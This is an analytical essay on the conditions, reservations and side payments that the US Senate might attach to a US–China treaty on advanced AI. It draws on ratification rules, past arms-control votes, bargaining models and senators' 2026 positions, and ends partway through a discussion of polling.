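# Likely conditions and side payments for Senate consent to an AI treaty

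## How the Senate attaches conditions, and what an AI treaty might contain

Article II of the US Constitution lets a president make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. Neither party will hold two-thirds of the seats in 2027, so a treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would need votes from both. Presidents won such votes for earlier arms control treaties partly by accepting senators' terms. Senators wrote some of these terms into the resolution of ratification, the document by which the Senate consents to a treaty. Others were side payments, which are benefits outside the treaty that a president promised in return for votes, such as money for a weapons programme or a separate law.

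No treaty limiting advanced AI is before the Senate, and nobody seems to have published a forecast of the terms one would attract. Any forecast has to rely on inference from the Senate's rules, its treatment of earlier treaties, and the current positions of senators and foreign governments. The terms would also depend a good deal on what the treaty requires. A ban on training large models, with inspectors in every big data centre, would raise objections that an agreement on common safety tests would not.

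### From signature to ratification

After signing a treaty, the president sends it to the Senate, which refers it to its Committee on Foreign Relations. According to *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, the committee can report the treaty back with a favourable recommendation, an unfavourable one or none, or it can choose not to act. If it does not act, the treaty stays with the committee from one two-year Congress to the next. If the committee has reported a treaty but the full Senate has not finished with it when a Congress ends, the treaty returns to the committee, which must report it again.

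The committee also drafts the resolution of ratification, and has sole jurisdiction to do so, according to *The Basics of Treaty Ratification in the U.S. Senate* (2010), a primer from the Council for a Livable World, an arms control advocacy group. The Armed Services and Intelligence committees often hold their own hearings, but they can only send their views to Foreign Relations. An AI treaty would probably strain this arrangement, because the Banking Committee handles export controls and the Commerce Committee handles much of technology policy. Members of those committees would have to bargain with Foreign Relations or bring their conditions to the floor.

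Senate rules provide for two stages of floor consideration. Senators first consider the text of the treaty and may amend it. They then take up the resolution of ratification, when they can no longer amend the treaty's text but can attach statements and requirements to the resolution. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate often skips the first stage by unanimous consent. Each addition to the resolution requires a simple majority. Approving the resolution requires two-thirds of the senators present and voting, as does postponing the treaty indefinitely.

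With all 100 senators voting, 51 can add a condition, but 67 must then accept the whole package, so 34 can defeat it. Because of this gap, a senator who intends to vote no can still help write the terms, and may have reason to make them as demanding as possible. A majority can also remove conditions. In 1997 the committee's resolution for the Chemical Weapons Convention contained five conditions that the treaty's supporters regarded as fatal, and the Senate struck all five before it consented. In practice a simple majority may not be enough, since reservations are open to extended debate and closing debate normally takes 60 votes.

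After the Senate consents, the president ratifies the treaty by signing an instrument of ratification and depositing it, or exchanging it with the other party. A president who dislikes the Senate's terms can decline to do so. The process can also take longer than supporters hope. In March 2010 the Council for a Livable World thought that New START, a treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, could get through within five to six months of the end of negotiations if opponents did not try to delay it. The two presidents signed it that April, and the Senate consented in late December.

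### What each kind of statement binds

Senators can attach terms to a treaty in several ways, and people often call all of them "conditions". To see how they differ, suppose an AI treaty has a clause that lets inspectors enter any data centre above a certain size and examine its computers.

An amendment would change the treaty's text, and the other parties would have to agree to the new wording, which amounts to reopening the negotiation. The Senate amended a general arbitration treaty with Great Britain in 1912 before consenting to it, according to GPO's *Treaties*, a chapter in the manual of Senate precedents printed by the Government Publishing Office (GPO). The Council for a Livable World is therefore wrong to claim that the Senate has never amended a treaty. President Taft never ratified the amended treaty.

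A reservation would change the United States' obligations under the treaty without changing its text. For example, the Senate might consent on the condition that inspectors may not copy model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, even if the text would allow it. Other parties may have to accept a reservation before it takes effect between them and the United States, and the rules for this differ for bilateral and multilateral treaties.

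An understanding records how the United States reads a term, for example that "computers" means the chips and not the models stored on them. It is not supposed to alter any obligation, so partners need not agree to it. They may still object if they think the reading narrows the duty, which would make the understanding a reservation in effect. A declaration states a policy or a legal position. A common one is that the treaty is not self-executing, meaning that US courts cannot apply it until Congress passes a law implementing it.

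A condition, in the narrow sense, binds only the president. The Senate might require him to certify, before he deposits the instrument of ratification, that the inspection rules protect American companies' models. China would have no obligations under such a condition and would not have to sign anything. A condition could still affect China if it required the president to certify something about China's conduct, because he would need information that only China may be able to provide.

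Side payments have the least legal force. A president's promise to fund data centres or support a bill depends on later budgets and votes, although senators can reduce the risk by passing the bill before they consent to the treaty.

A provision's label does not determine which of these it is. Under a 1978 precedent in the chapter that GPO prints, a proposal directed at an article of a treaty is an amendment to the treaty even if it is labeled an understanding. The rules do not define the scope of amendments and reservations, and when senators dispute whether something is a reservation, the presiding officer should put the question to the Senate. A simple majority therefore decides, in effect, whether a demand has to go back to the other parties as a change of text.

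As for what a condition can require, the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) gives a useful inventory of the tools by which Congress supervises agreements. They include:

- certifications by the president, with periodic renewal
- the agreement of several agencies before a certification counts
- regular reports and audits of compliance
- the withholding of funds
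- expiry dates, after which an authorisation lapses unless Congress renews it.

The inventory comes from laws on executive agreements, which presidents make without a two-thirds vote, but senators could write most of the same devices into a resolution of ratification.

Executive agreements are also the obvious way around the Senate. Presidents now use them and non-binding instruments more often than treaties. Congress can respond with what the Congressional Research Service calls "report-and-wait" laws, which require the executive branch to submit an agreement and wait a set period before it takes effect. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act also bars the executive branch from obliging the country to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with authority from Congress. It is unsettled whether a cap on AI training would count as a limit on armaments,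 but opponents of a cap would surely argue that it does.

### Two model agreements

Proposals for an AI treaty range from a near-total halt to little more than a hotline. Two models cover most of that range. A limits treaty caps AI training and verifies the cap by monitoring and inspection. A testing treaty does not restrict training but commits the parties to common safety tests.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a full draft of the limits treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues want states to stop progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can build it safely, which they think may take decades.

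The draft measures a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP. It prohibits training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Developers need approval and must accept monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and there are no restrictions on scale below 10<sup>22</sup>. The ceiling is low enough that companies had already released models above it for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

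To enforce the cap, the parties would have to know where the chips are. The draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs around 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at a common precision, and a well-run training job gets perhaps half of that. An unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily, by reaching 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about two weeks, but it would need about four years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at which the ban applies.

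Intelligence and police agencies would look for existing chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which one party demands at a site of its choosing. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would later reduce the need for visits.

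The draft also restricts research, which is likely to be its most contentious part in the United States. Better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an unmonitored run just below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would, after a little over four years, match what a run at the 10<sup>24</sup> ceiling achieves today (3<sup>4.2</sup> is about 100). A cap on computation alone would therefore lose its effect within roughly one presidential term. To prevent this, the draft prohibits research that advances general AI capabilities or undermines verification, and relies on whistleblowers, intelligence and interviews with researchers to detect breaches. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The Senate would very probably attach a free-speech reservation, as it did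 when it consented to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992.

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. Members would use export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment against states that stayed outside, then sanctions, and as a last resort other means of disrupting a dangerous project. Today's US chip controls fall heavily on China, which would be a founding member. The draft mainly intends export controls for non-members, so a senator who wanted to keep the current controls on China would be asking for something beyond that purpose.

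Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead in AI, forgo useful capabilities, risk leaks of sensitive information through verification, and impose losses on industry and financial markets. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist, and they propose to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures. The drawbacks they list are a more useful guide to Senate bargaining than the benefits, because a senator could ask for protection against each one or compensation for it.

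The testing treaty has no comparable draft, so its contents have to come from current proposals. In September 2026, seventeen Democratic senators wrote to President Trump before his summit with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. They asked for common rules on testing advanced AI systems, as IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a release from the committee's Democrats, describes the aim as a formal agreement on guardrails and global standards for frontier models (the most capable ones).

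In the version considered here, each party would run agreed tests on its most advanced models before release, notify the other promptly of serious incidents, and accept some check that it had done both. Without that check, the treaty would be little more than an exchange of good intentions. But the check is also where trouble with senators would start, since someone has to see enough of a company's model to know that the test was real. The treaty would not cap training, move chips or restrict research, so most of the costs acknowledged in the MIRI draft would shrink or disappear, and presumably much of the demand for compensation would too. The two kinds of treaty overlap somewhat. The seventeen senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development, which would belong in a limits treaty.

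### Six earlier votes

Six agreements recur as precedents, four of them arms control treaties in the usual sense. The Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) matters for its inspection terms, and the Kigali Amendment, an environmental agreement, is a recent case of senators from both parties accepting limits on an industry. Republicans were the more reluctant party in every recorded Senate vote on these agreements.

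| Agreement | Subject | Year | Vote | Needed | Republican yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | 1963 | 80–19 | 66 | 25 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Ban on chemical weapons, with inspection of industry | 1997 | 74–26 | 67 | 29 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Ban on all nuclear test explosions | 1999 | 48–51 | 66 | 4 |
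| US Additional Protocol with the IAEA | Wider inspection of US civil nuclear activities | 2004 | No roll call | – | – |
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 2010 | 71–26 | 65 | 13 |
| Kigali Amendment | Phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of coolant gases | 2022 | 69–27 | 64 | 21 |

In 1963, three-quarters of voting Republicans and five-sixths of voting Democrats supported the treaty. The later votes depended much more on a Republican minority. Given the Democratic votes in favour, the Chemical Weapons Convention and, two years later, the Comprehensive Test Ban each needed 22 Republican votes; the first got 29 and the second got 4. New START passed with six votes to spare and Kigali with five, so one badly judged condition or missing promise could plausibly have defeated either. Six cases are too few to support much more than that, and none of them restrained a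 technology on which private companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced negotiations on a binding AI treaty between them. They have a dialogue, a warning channel whose workings remain vague, and an oral understanding about weapons. The United States did sign a binding AI treaty in 2024, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, but that treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains no training caps or inspections of the kind described above.

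On September 24, just before his summit with Xi, Trump said that both countries opposed AI guardrails and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice, according to an Associated Press report in Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reported the same day, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, that officials had already held a first round of talks. By the 26th, both governments had announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts, which match almost word for word except that the American one says "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one says "AI". Neither text commits either government to a limit or a test. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and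 China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agenda for AI talks with China that resembled the terms of a testing treaty. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents. The fullest quotations come from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the same aims. Exchanging practices would not oblige either country to adopt them, and the agenda as reported contained no compliance checks.

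Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. No written statement after the talks included this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted, so the Senate has nothing to consent to yet. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

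Trump's position is unclear. Hours before he met Xi, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported. A day later he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The statements are compatible if Trump objects to international bodies but not to a deal between two presidents. If that guess is right, he might accept a two-country agreement but would resist anything like the MIRI draft's technical body. He might also prefer an executive agreement to a treaty. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, but its foreign ministry told reporters in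 September that it was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Relations have worsened since Shenzhen. The United States has tightened its curbs on Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in third countries, which Beijing called "economic coercion". On 30 November, Washington warned American firms of growing risks in China. China's commerce ministry accused it the next day of "malicious smearing", according to *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The two presidents expect to meet again later in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

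## Who would have to be won over: bargaining models, vote statistics and surveys

If Trump and Xi turned their dialogue into a binding treaty in 2027, it would go to a Senate that Democrats control. CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026) reports 56 Democratic seats and 44 Republican ones in the new chamber. Two of the 56 senators caucus with the Democrats but don't belong to the party, according to Hanson's *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (2026).

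With all 100 senators present, consent takes 67 votes. If every Democrat votes yes, the treaty needs 11 Republicans, plus one more for each Democrat who votes no.

| Democrats voting no | Republicans needed | Share of the 44 Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 25% |
| 3 | 14 | 32% |
| 6 | 17 | 39% |
| 12 | 23 | 52% |

Absences lower the number of votes needed, because the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present. If three Republicans stay away, the threshold drops from 67 to 65, and nine Republican votes are enough. An absence is therefore worth about two-thirds of a yes vote, and it lets a nervous senator help without going on record.

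The concessions required for consent depend on the last senator needed, not on the average Republican. If the Democrats all vote for the treaty, that senator is the eleventh most willing Republican, who may be much easier to satisfy than the twenty-third. A condition can also lose more votes than it gains, as when a promise wins over two Republicans but drives away three Democrats.

Republicans will also find it harder to write conditions than to block the treaty. Adding a condition takes a simple majority, so even if all 44 Republicans voted together, they would need seven Democrats, or six and the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Republicans would therefore have to get most of their terms through bargaining, with Democrats voting for conditions they would not have proposed themselves, because the treaty would otherwise fail.

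### Bargaining at home and abroad

The standard way to think about this kind of bargaining is the "two-level game", which the political scientist Robert Putnam described in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). A leader negotiates with a foreign government and, at the same time, with the people at home who must approve the result. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win approval at home the "win-set". A treaty is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

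Suppose the only open question is how many data centre inspections each country may demand in a year. Suppose also that China would accept up to 20, and that the Senate would consent to any treaty with at least 8. Both would then accept any number from 8 to 20. If senators raise their minimum to 15, only the deals that American negotiators prefer remain. If they raise it to 25, no deal is possible because China would not accept that many.

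A demanding legislature can help a negotiator, up to a point. Nearly thirty years before Putnam, the economist Thomas Schelling had already argued that a negotiator who visibly cannot concede is in a strong position but risks deadlock. American presidents have used the tactic. Putnam recounts that during the Panama Canal negotiations, the secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to find the treaty acceptable.

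The tactic would probably work less well for an AI treaty, since many of its duties would be reciprocal. Senators who want 25 inspections a year in China would have to accept 25 in the United States, and some of the same senators would object to foreign inspectors in an American company's data centre. The Senate would then have a maximum number of inspections it would accept as well as a minimum, and its win-set might be narrow, or even empty, before China's demands are considered. Schelling's argument fits one-sided demands better, such as keeping American export controls.

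A narrow win-set also makes a government a less reliable partner. Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which a leader cannot get the promise approved at home. Chinese officials would have to worry about both. Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 and the Senate rejected it three years later, so an American signature alone gives little assurance of ratification. A Chinese negotiator aware of this might hold back concessions until the Senate had voted, or insist that leading senators signal their agreement in advance.

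A treaty would involve domestic bargaining in China too. Putnam stated that ratification need not be democratic, citing the Japanese military's role in approving the London Naval Treaty in 1930. The party leadership, the armed forces and the large AI companies might all have some say in what Xi could deliver, though outsiders can see much less of that bargaining than of the Senate's.

International pressure can also help a losing faction at home. Putnam's main case was a 1978 summit in Bonn, where Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and Jimmy Carter promised to remove controls on American oil prices. In each government a minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and the summit gave it enough influence to win. Carter's officials even invited other governments to press them harder on oil imports. If the same holds for AI, senators who have failed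 to pass a domestic law on AI testing may see a treaty with China as a way to get one.

In this framework, a reservation can push the agreement outside China's win-set, while a condition on the president or a side payment can win over more senators without changing China's obligations. This is a good reason to expect presidents to offer conditions and side payments first.

### Why a dove pays more

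Jimmy Carter and Barack Obama had to offer more for their nuclear treaties than Richard Nixon and George W. Bush did for theirs. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz explain the difference with a formal model in *The Ratification Premium* (2018). They argue that a dove could have gone to China, as the hawkish Nixon did, but would have had to make more concessions at home. These extra concessions are the ratification premium.

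The model assumes that each American politician weighs the cost of military effort against the advantage it brings over a rival. The politician's utility is

U = (1 − m<sub>D</sub>) + g × m<sub>D</sub> / (m<sub>D</sub> + m<sub>F</sub>)

where m<sub>D</sub> is the share of national resources that the United States spends on its military, m<sub>F</sub> is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician values advantage abroad relative to consumption at home. Hawks have a high g and doves a low one.

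The president and a specialist in the Senate know whether the rival would keep its side of a treaty, but most senators do not. An example with illustrative numbers, which are not from the article, shows why this matters. Both countries spend 0.25, and a treaty would cut both to 0.15. The president is a dove with g = 0.64, and the senator with the deciding vote has g = 1.44.

| | No treaty | Both countries cut | Only the United States cuts |
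|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Deciding senator | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.39 |

The president gains from the treaty even if the rival cheats, because he wanted to spend less anyway, so the senator can't infer from his signature whether the rival will comply. She gains 0.10 if the rival complies and loses 0.08 if it does not, so she should vote yes only if she thinks the chance of compliance is above 44% (0.08 / 0.18). If the president shared her preferences, he would sign only when the rival was going to comply, and she could take his signature as proof.

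If better monitoring let the United States catch cheating early enough to limit the loss to 0.02, she would need only a 17% chance of compliance. Senators presumably care so much about verification and withdrawal rights because these terms make a treaty worth accepting even when they trust neither the president nor the rival.

The dove can get around this problem with the help of the specialist, a hawkish senator who knows the facts. If he endorses the treaty, the other senators can infer that it is safe. But he can ask for something in return, and if he belongs to the other party, he may also benefit from denying the president a victory. If this benefit is worth 0.12 to him and his g is also 1.44, he would need a payment of at least 0.02 to endorse a treaty that the rival will keep, and at least 0.20 to endorse one that it will break. The other senators can see what he received, so a small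 payment reassures them even though they know that the president bought the endorsement.

Kreps and colleagues work out what happens to five types of president when no side payments are available:

| President | Preference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Will not cut as far as the rival requires | No treaty |
| Moderate hawk | Accepts the rival's minimum, but only if the rival will comply | Senate consents |
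| Moderate | Wants somewhat deeper cuts, on the same condition | Senate consents |
| Moderate dove | Wants deeper cuts than the Senate will accept, but would not make even the Senate's maximum if the rival cheated | Senate consents to the deepest cut it can tolerate |
| Dove | Would make that cut even if the rival cheated | Needs an endorsement, or risks defeat |

Side payments help the dove get deeper cuts, but they are not necessarily worthwhile. A president may prefer to risk losing the vote.

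In an extension of the model to an AI treaty, "military effort" would become something like effort on advanced AI, and the "cut" would be whatever the treaty makes the United States give up. Kreps and colleagues expect an endorser to ask for more effort in areas the treaty does not cover, since a favour unrelated to defence would look bad and weaken his claim that the deal is safe. By that logic, a hawk who endorsed a cap on training would be more likely to ask for things like secure government data centres, tighter chip controls or money for military uses of AI than for a new motorway in his home state.

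The model leaves out a lot, including the rival's reaction to the side payments. If the side payments made China unsafe, it could reject the treaty, though Kreps and colleagues note that the Soviet Union and Russia do not seem to have objected to the defence increases that Carter and Obama offered. In the model, the treaty and the side payment also either both take effect or both fail, whereas a future Congress can cut a promised programme while the treaty stays in force. Senators who see this risk will want the money or the law in place before they vote.

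### What the voting record supports

Kreps and colleagues test their argument on two pairs of treaties. Nixon's SALT I, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, went through easily. Carter came close to a deal on its successor, SALT II, by offering higher defence spending, but a series of crises then changed how Americans saw the Soviet Union, and winning consent would have taken more concessions than he could offer. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia on nuclear reductions also went through easily, while Obama agreed to a major nuclear modernisation to win consent to New START. The pattern fits the theory, but it rests on four cases, and the treaties differed in more than the president's party.

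They also list fifteen arms control agreements involving the Soviet Union or Russia, fourteen of which reached a vote. Republican presidents signed nine of those fourteen, and at least 88% of voting Republicans supported each one. For the five that Democratic presidents signed, Republican support was 76%, 100%, 80%, 7% and 32%. At least 83% of voting Democrats supported each of the fourteen.

Timing explains some of what looks like strong evidence for a hawk's advantage. The two low figures come from 1999 and 2010, when the parties were further apart than in the 1960s. In the model, polarisation raises the premium by widening the gap between a Democratic president and the deciding senator, and by increasing the opposition's reward for defeating the president. Kreps and colleagues point out that partisan and hawkish senators are hard to tell apart because they behave alike.

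A Republican president's signature may still help win Republican votes after he leaves office. George H. W. Bush signed START II in January 1993, and 91% of voting Republicans supported it three years later under Clinton. But Bush's administration signed the Chemical Weapons Convention that same month, and only 29 of 55 Republicans voted for it in 1997. An AI treaty that required inspections of private companies would resemble the convention more than START II.

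Only one of the fourteen votes failed, but this record overstates how readily the Senate consents, because presidents choose what to put to a vote. Putnam observed that negotiators who knew exactly what their legislatures would accept would never submit an agreement that was going to lose, and that the expectation of defeat can end a negotiation without any formal decision. SALT II is the only agreement on the list that did not get a vote, because Carter withdrew it in 1980. The list also leaves out agreements that nobody negotiated because they looked hopeless.

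The same selection affects any statistical study of the reservations and conditions that senators attach. The record covers only treaties that a president thought could pass on tolerable terms. Treaties that would have needed much heavier terms probably never reached the Senate, so past averages likely understate the terms senators would attach to a contentious AI treaty. This problem is worse for the limits treaty, which has no close precedent, than for the testing treaty.

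### Where senators stand on AI

Most support for an agreement with China has so far come from Democrats. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with them, has gone furthest. In September 2026 he called on Trump to negotiate a comprehensive treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, as the progressive news site Common Dreams reported. His proposal is close to a limits treaty, and he compared it to the nuclear agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev.

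The letter that seventeen Democrats sent to Trump later that month is closer to a testing treaty. The senators also ask for human control of autonomous systems and for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to the text published by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats. Even senators who want an agreement are asking for proof that China complies. A verification condition could probably win a majority that includes many Democrats, and it need not be a concession to the other side.

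Seventeen signatures are far short of 56 votes. The letter supports talks, which is easier than supporting a treaty text, and senators may have had various reasons not to sign. Democrats have usually voted for arms control, but some might not accept a treaty limiting AI. Some represent states with large data centres or technology companies, and none has yet had to choose between a cap on training and a local employer.

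Republicans have spoken more about domestic rules and competition with China than about treaties. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, was negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but the talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he wanted to move forward and was "frustrated" by the lack of agreement. If the two parties could not agree on a domestic bill that gives China no rights, they would presumably find a treaty harder. A treaty might be easier, though, if some senators object mainly to restrictions that bind only American companies.

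Josh Hawley of Missouri wants to restrict AI companies. At a hearing on 30 September, he proposed making developers and users liable for harm their AI agents cause and increasing criminal penalties, the government technology outlet MeriTalk reported. He also rejected an antitrust exemption for AI companies and did not want them to write their own regulations or collude any further. He did not take a position on whether AI threatens humanity's existence.

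Given Hawley's position, a liability law could be a plausible side payment for his vote, although he has not offered such a trade. A testing treaty might lose his vote if it required companies to share safety methods with each other, particularly if they needed relief from antitrust law to do so.

Other Republicans at the same hearing put competition first. Joni Ernst of Iowa said the United States must not fall behind China, and Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly stressed the need to stay competitive. Ernst is leaving the Senate, and a Democrat, Josh Turek, will take her seat. To win over most of the remaining 44, a president would have to answer Scott's concern by showing that the treaty would leave the United States ahead. A treaty that required only common testing would therefore have a much better chance than one that froze training for both sides.

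Few Republicans in the new Senate have endorsed arms control before. Thirteen Republican senators voted for New START in 2010, but at most one of them, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, will be in the chamber in January, because Susan Collins of Maine has lost her seat and the others left earlier. A president would need new endorsers, and it isn't obvious who they would be for an AI treaty. A senator on the Armed Services or Intelligence committee may know a great deal about missiles or espionage but be unable to tell colleagues whether a test of a frontier model is sound. If so, endorsements might have to come partly from outside the Senate, for example from military leaders or the heads of intelligence agencies.

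Democrats will decide when and how the Senate considers a treaty. Chris Coons of Delaware, who is next in seniority to the retiring Jeanne Shaheen, would probably chair Foreign Relations and so have great influence over the first draft of the resolution of ratification. Chuck Schumer will control the floor schedule. He beat Chris Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12 in the party's leadership election on 1 December. ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026) describes Van Hollen as the candidate of the more progressive wing.

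That ballot was about leadership, not AI, so it is not evidence that twelve senators would oppose a treaty. Sanders evidently wants one more than Schumer does, and other progressives may too. But if twelve Democrats refused to support a treaty, for whatever reason, the president would need 23 Republicans, more than half of those in the Senate.

### How the price depends on the president

#### A treaty from Trump

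Trump is unlikely to face the suspicion that doves usually do. In September he said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep the American lead, as Common Dreams reported. He does not seem eager to restrain American AI regardless of what China does, so senators could take his signature on a treaty as some evidence in its favor. Among the treaties on the list that a Republican president signed, the lowest share of Republican senators in favor was 88%. With that share, Trump would have about 38 Republican votes and need only 29 of the 56 Democrats.

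Trump might never sign a limits treaty, however, because he looks like the plain hawk in the model, who will not give up as much as the other side requires. A testing treaty would require much smaller concessions, which he could accept.

The model does not cover the possibility that Trump wants an agreement for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as trade concessions or the prestige of a deal with Xi. Republicans who suspected this could no longer take his signature as evidence that China would comply, just as they could not take a dove's. They would then look to the party's China hawks for reassurance, and those hawks could ask for something in return for their support.

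Democrats would have their own demands. After his reelection as leader, Schumer spoke of "the dark cloud of Trump", and some of his members would be reluctant to give Trump a success before the 2028 elections. But Smith and Worcester (2026), in *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge*, report Trump's claim that Democratic senators had already phoned him about issues including health care, and that both sides wanted to make deals. The side payments for a Trump treaty might therefore go largely to Democrats, perhaps as domestic rules on AI testing or protections for workers. Earlier arms control treaties offer little guidance on such concessions, because their side payments went to people who wanted more defence spending.

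The approaching election could also delay a deal. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), a formal model of how domestic politics affects international bargaining, finds that hawks have more leverage to renegotiate after an election because they can credibly threaten to walk away. If voters judge candidates by what they would do in office, this advantage can lead hawks to reject deals that would benefit both countries. Applied to 2027 and 2028, the model suggests that some Republicans might prefer to wait and let their next nominee promise better terms.

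#### A treaty from a later Democratic president

A Democrat could become president in January 2029 at the earliest, and nobody can now predict the makeup of the Senate at that point. Past voting rates give a rough idea of how much the premium would matter. About a third of voting Republicans supported New START. At that rate, and with all 100 senators present, a united Democratic party would need 51 seats to reach 67 votes. At the 7% rate for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, it would need 65.

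Those two treaties differed in more than their side payments, so the fourteen seats do not measure what a good bargain can achieve. They do show that a Democratic president with an ordinary majority could hardly ignore Republican terms. He would probably have to offer side payments for an endorsement even if his own party supported the treaty unanimously, and they would be larger for a limits treaty, because the United States would be giving up more.

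Such a president would also be tempted to avoid the two-thirds vote, as Kreps and colleagues predict. Nixon sent the SALT I interim agreement to both houses of Congress, and the Senate approved it 88–2 and the House 329–7. With 56 Democrats in the Senate, a bill would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that usually end debate, while a treaty would need eleven to pass. This approach could still fail if opponents persuaded enough senators that a limit on AI belongs in a treaty.

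#### A treaty after an AI disaster

A disaster could reduce the concessions needed to win the Senate's consent by making the absence of a treaty look more dangerous. In the numerical example above, suppose senators come to believe that unrestrained competition does them an extra 0.05 of harm, which they can avoid only if both countries comply. The deciding senator's gain from a treaty that works rises from 0.10 to 0.15, and the chance of compliance she needs falls from 44% to 35%. The opposition might also gain less from defeating the president in an emergency.

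Much would depend on who caused the disaster. If an American company lost control of a system, or an accident hurt both countries, senators might want joint limits quickly. If they blamed a Chinese company or the Chinese military, they would probably trust China less. A senator whose estimate of the chance of compliance fell from 50% to 30% would switch from yes to no, despite the lower threshold. The crises that sank SALT II reduced trust in the Soviet Union in the same way.

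Smaller incidents have not been enough so far. The seventeen senators cited AI safety incidents as a reason for talks with China, and a few days later Cruz and Klobuchar said that their own negotiations had stalled. A disaster would have to persuade more senators than those incidents did, and its effect would have to last. The Senate consented to New START more than eight months after it was signed, and public attention to a disaster may fade in that time. A president who wanted to act before then might start with an executive agreement and seek consent to a treaty later.

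### Why favourable polls may not move the last senators

Supporters of a treaty often cite public opinion. Rufo Guerreschi, who leads a coalition that campaigns for an AI treaty between the United States and China, writes that 77% of American voters support a strong international AI treaty. He names no pollster, sample size, date or exact question. He attributes the figure to "all US voters" in one place, but in another he says that 63% of voters think it likely that humans will lose control of AI and that 77% "of them" support a treaty. If "them" means only that 63%, the supporters he counts are about 49% of all voters.

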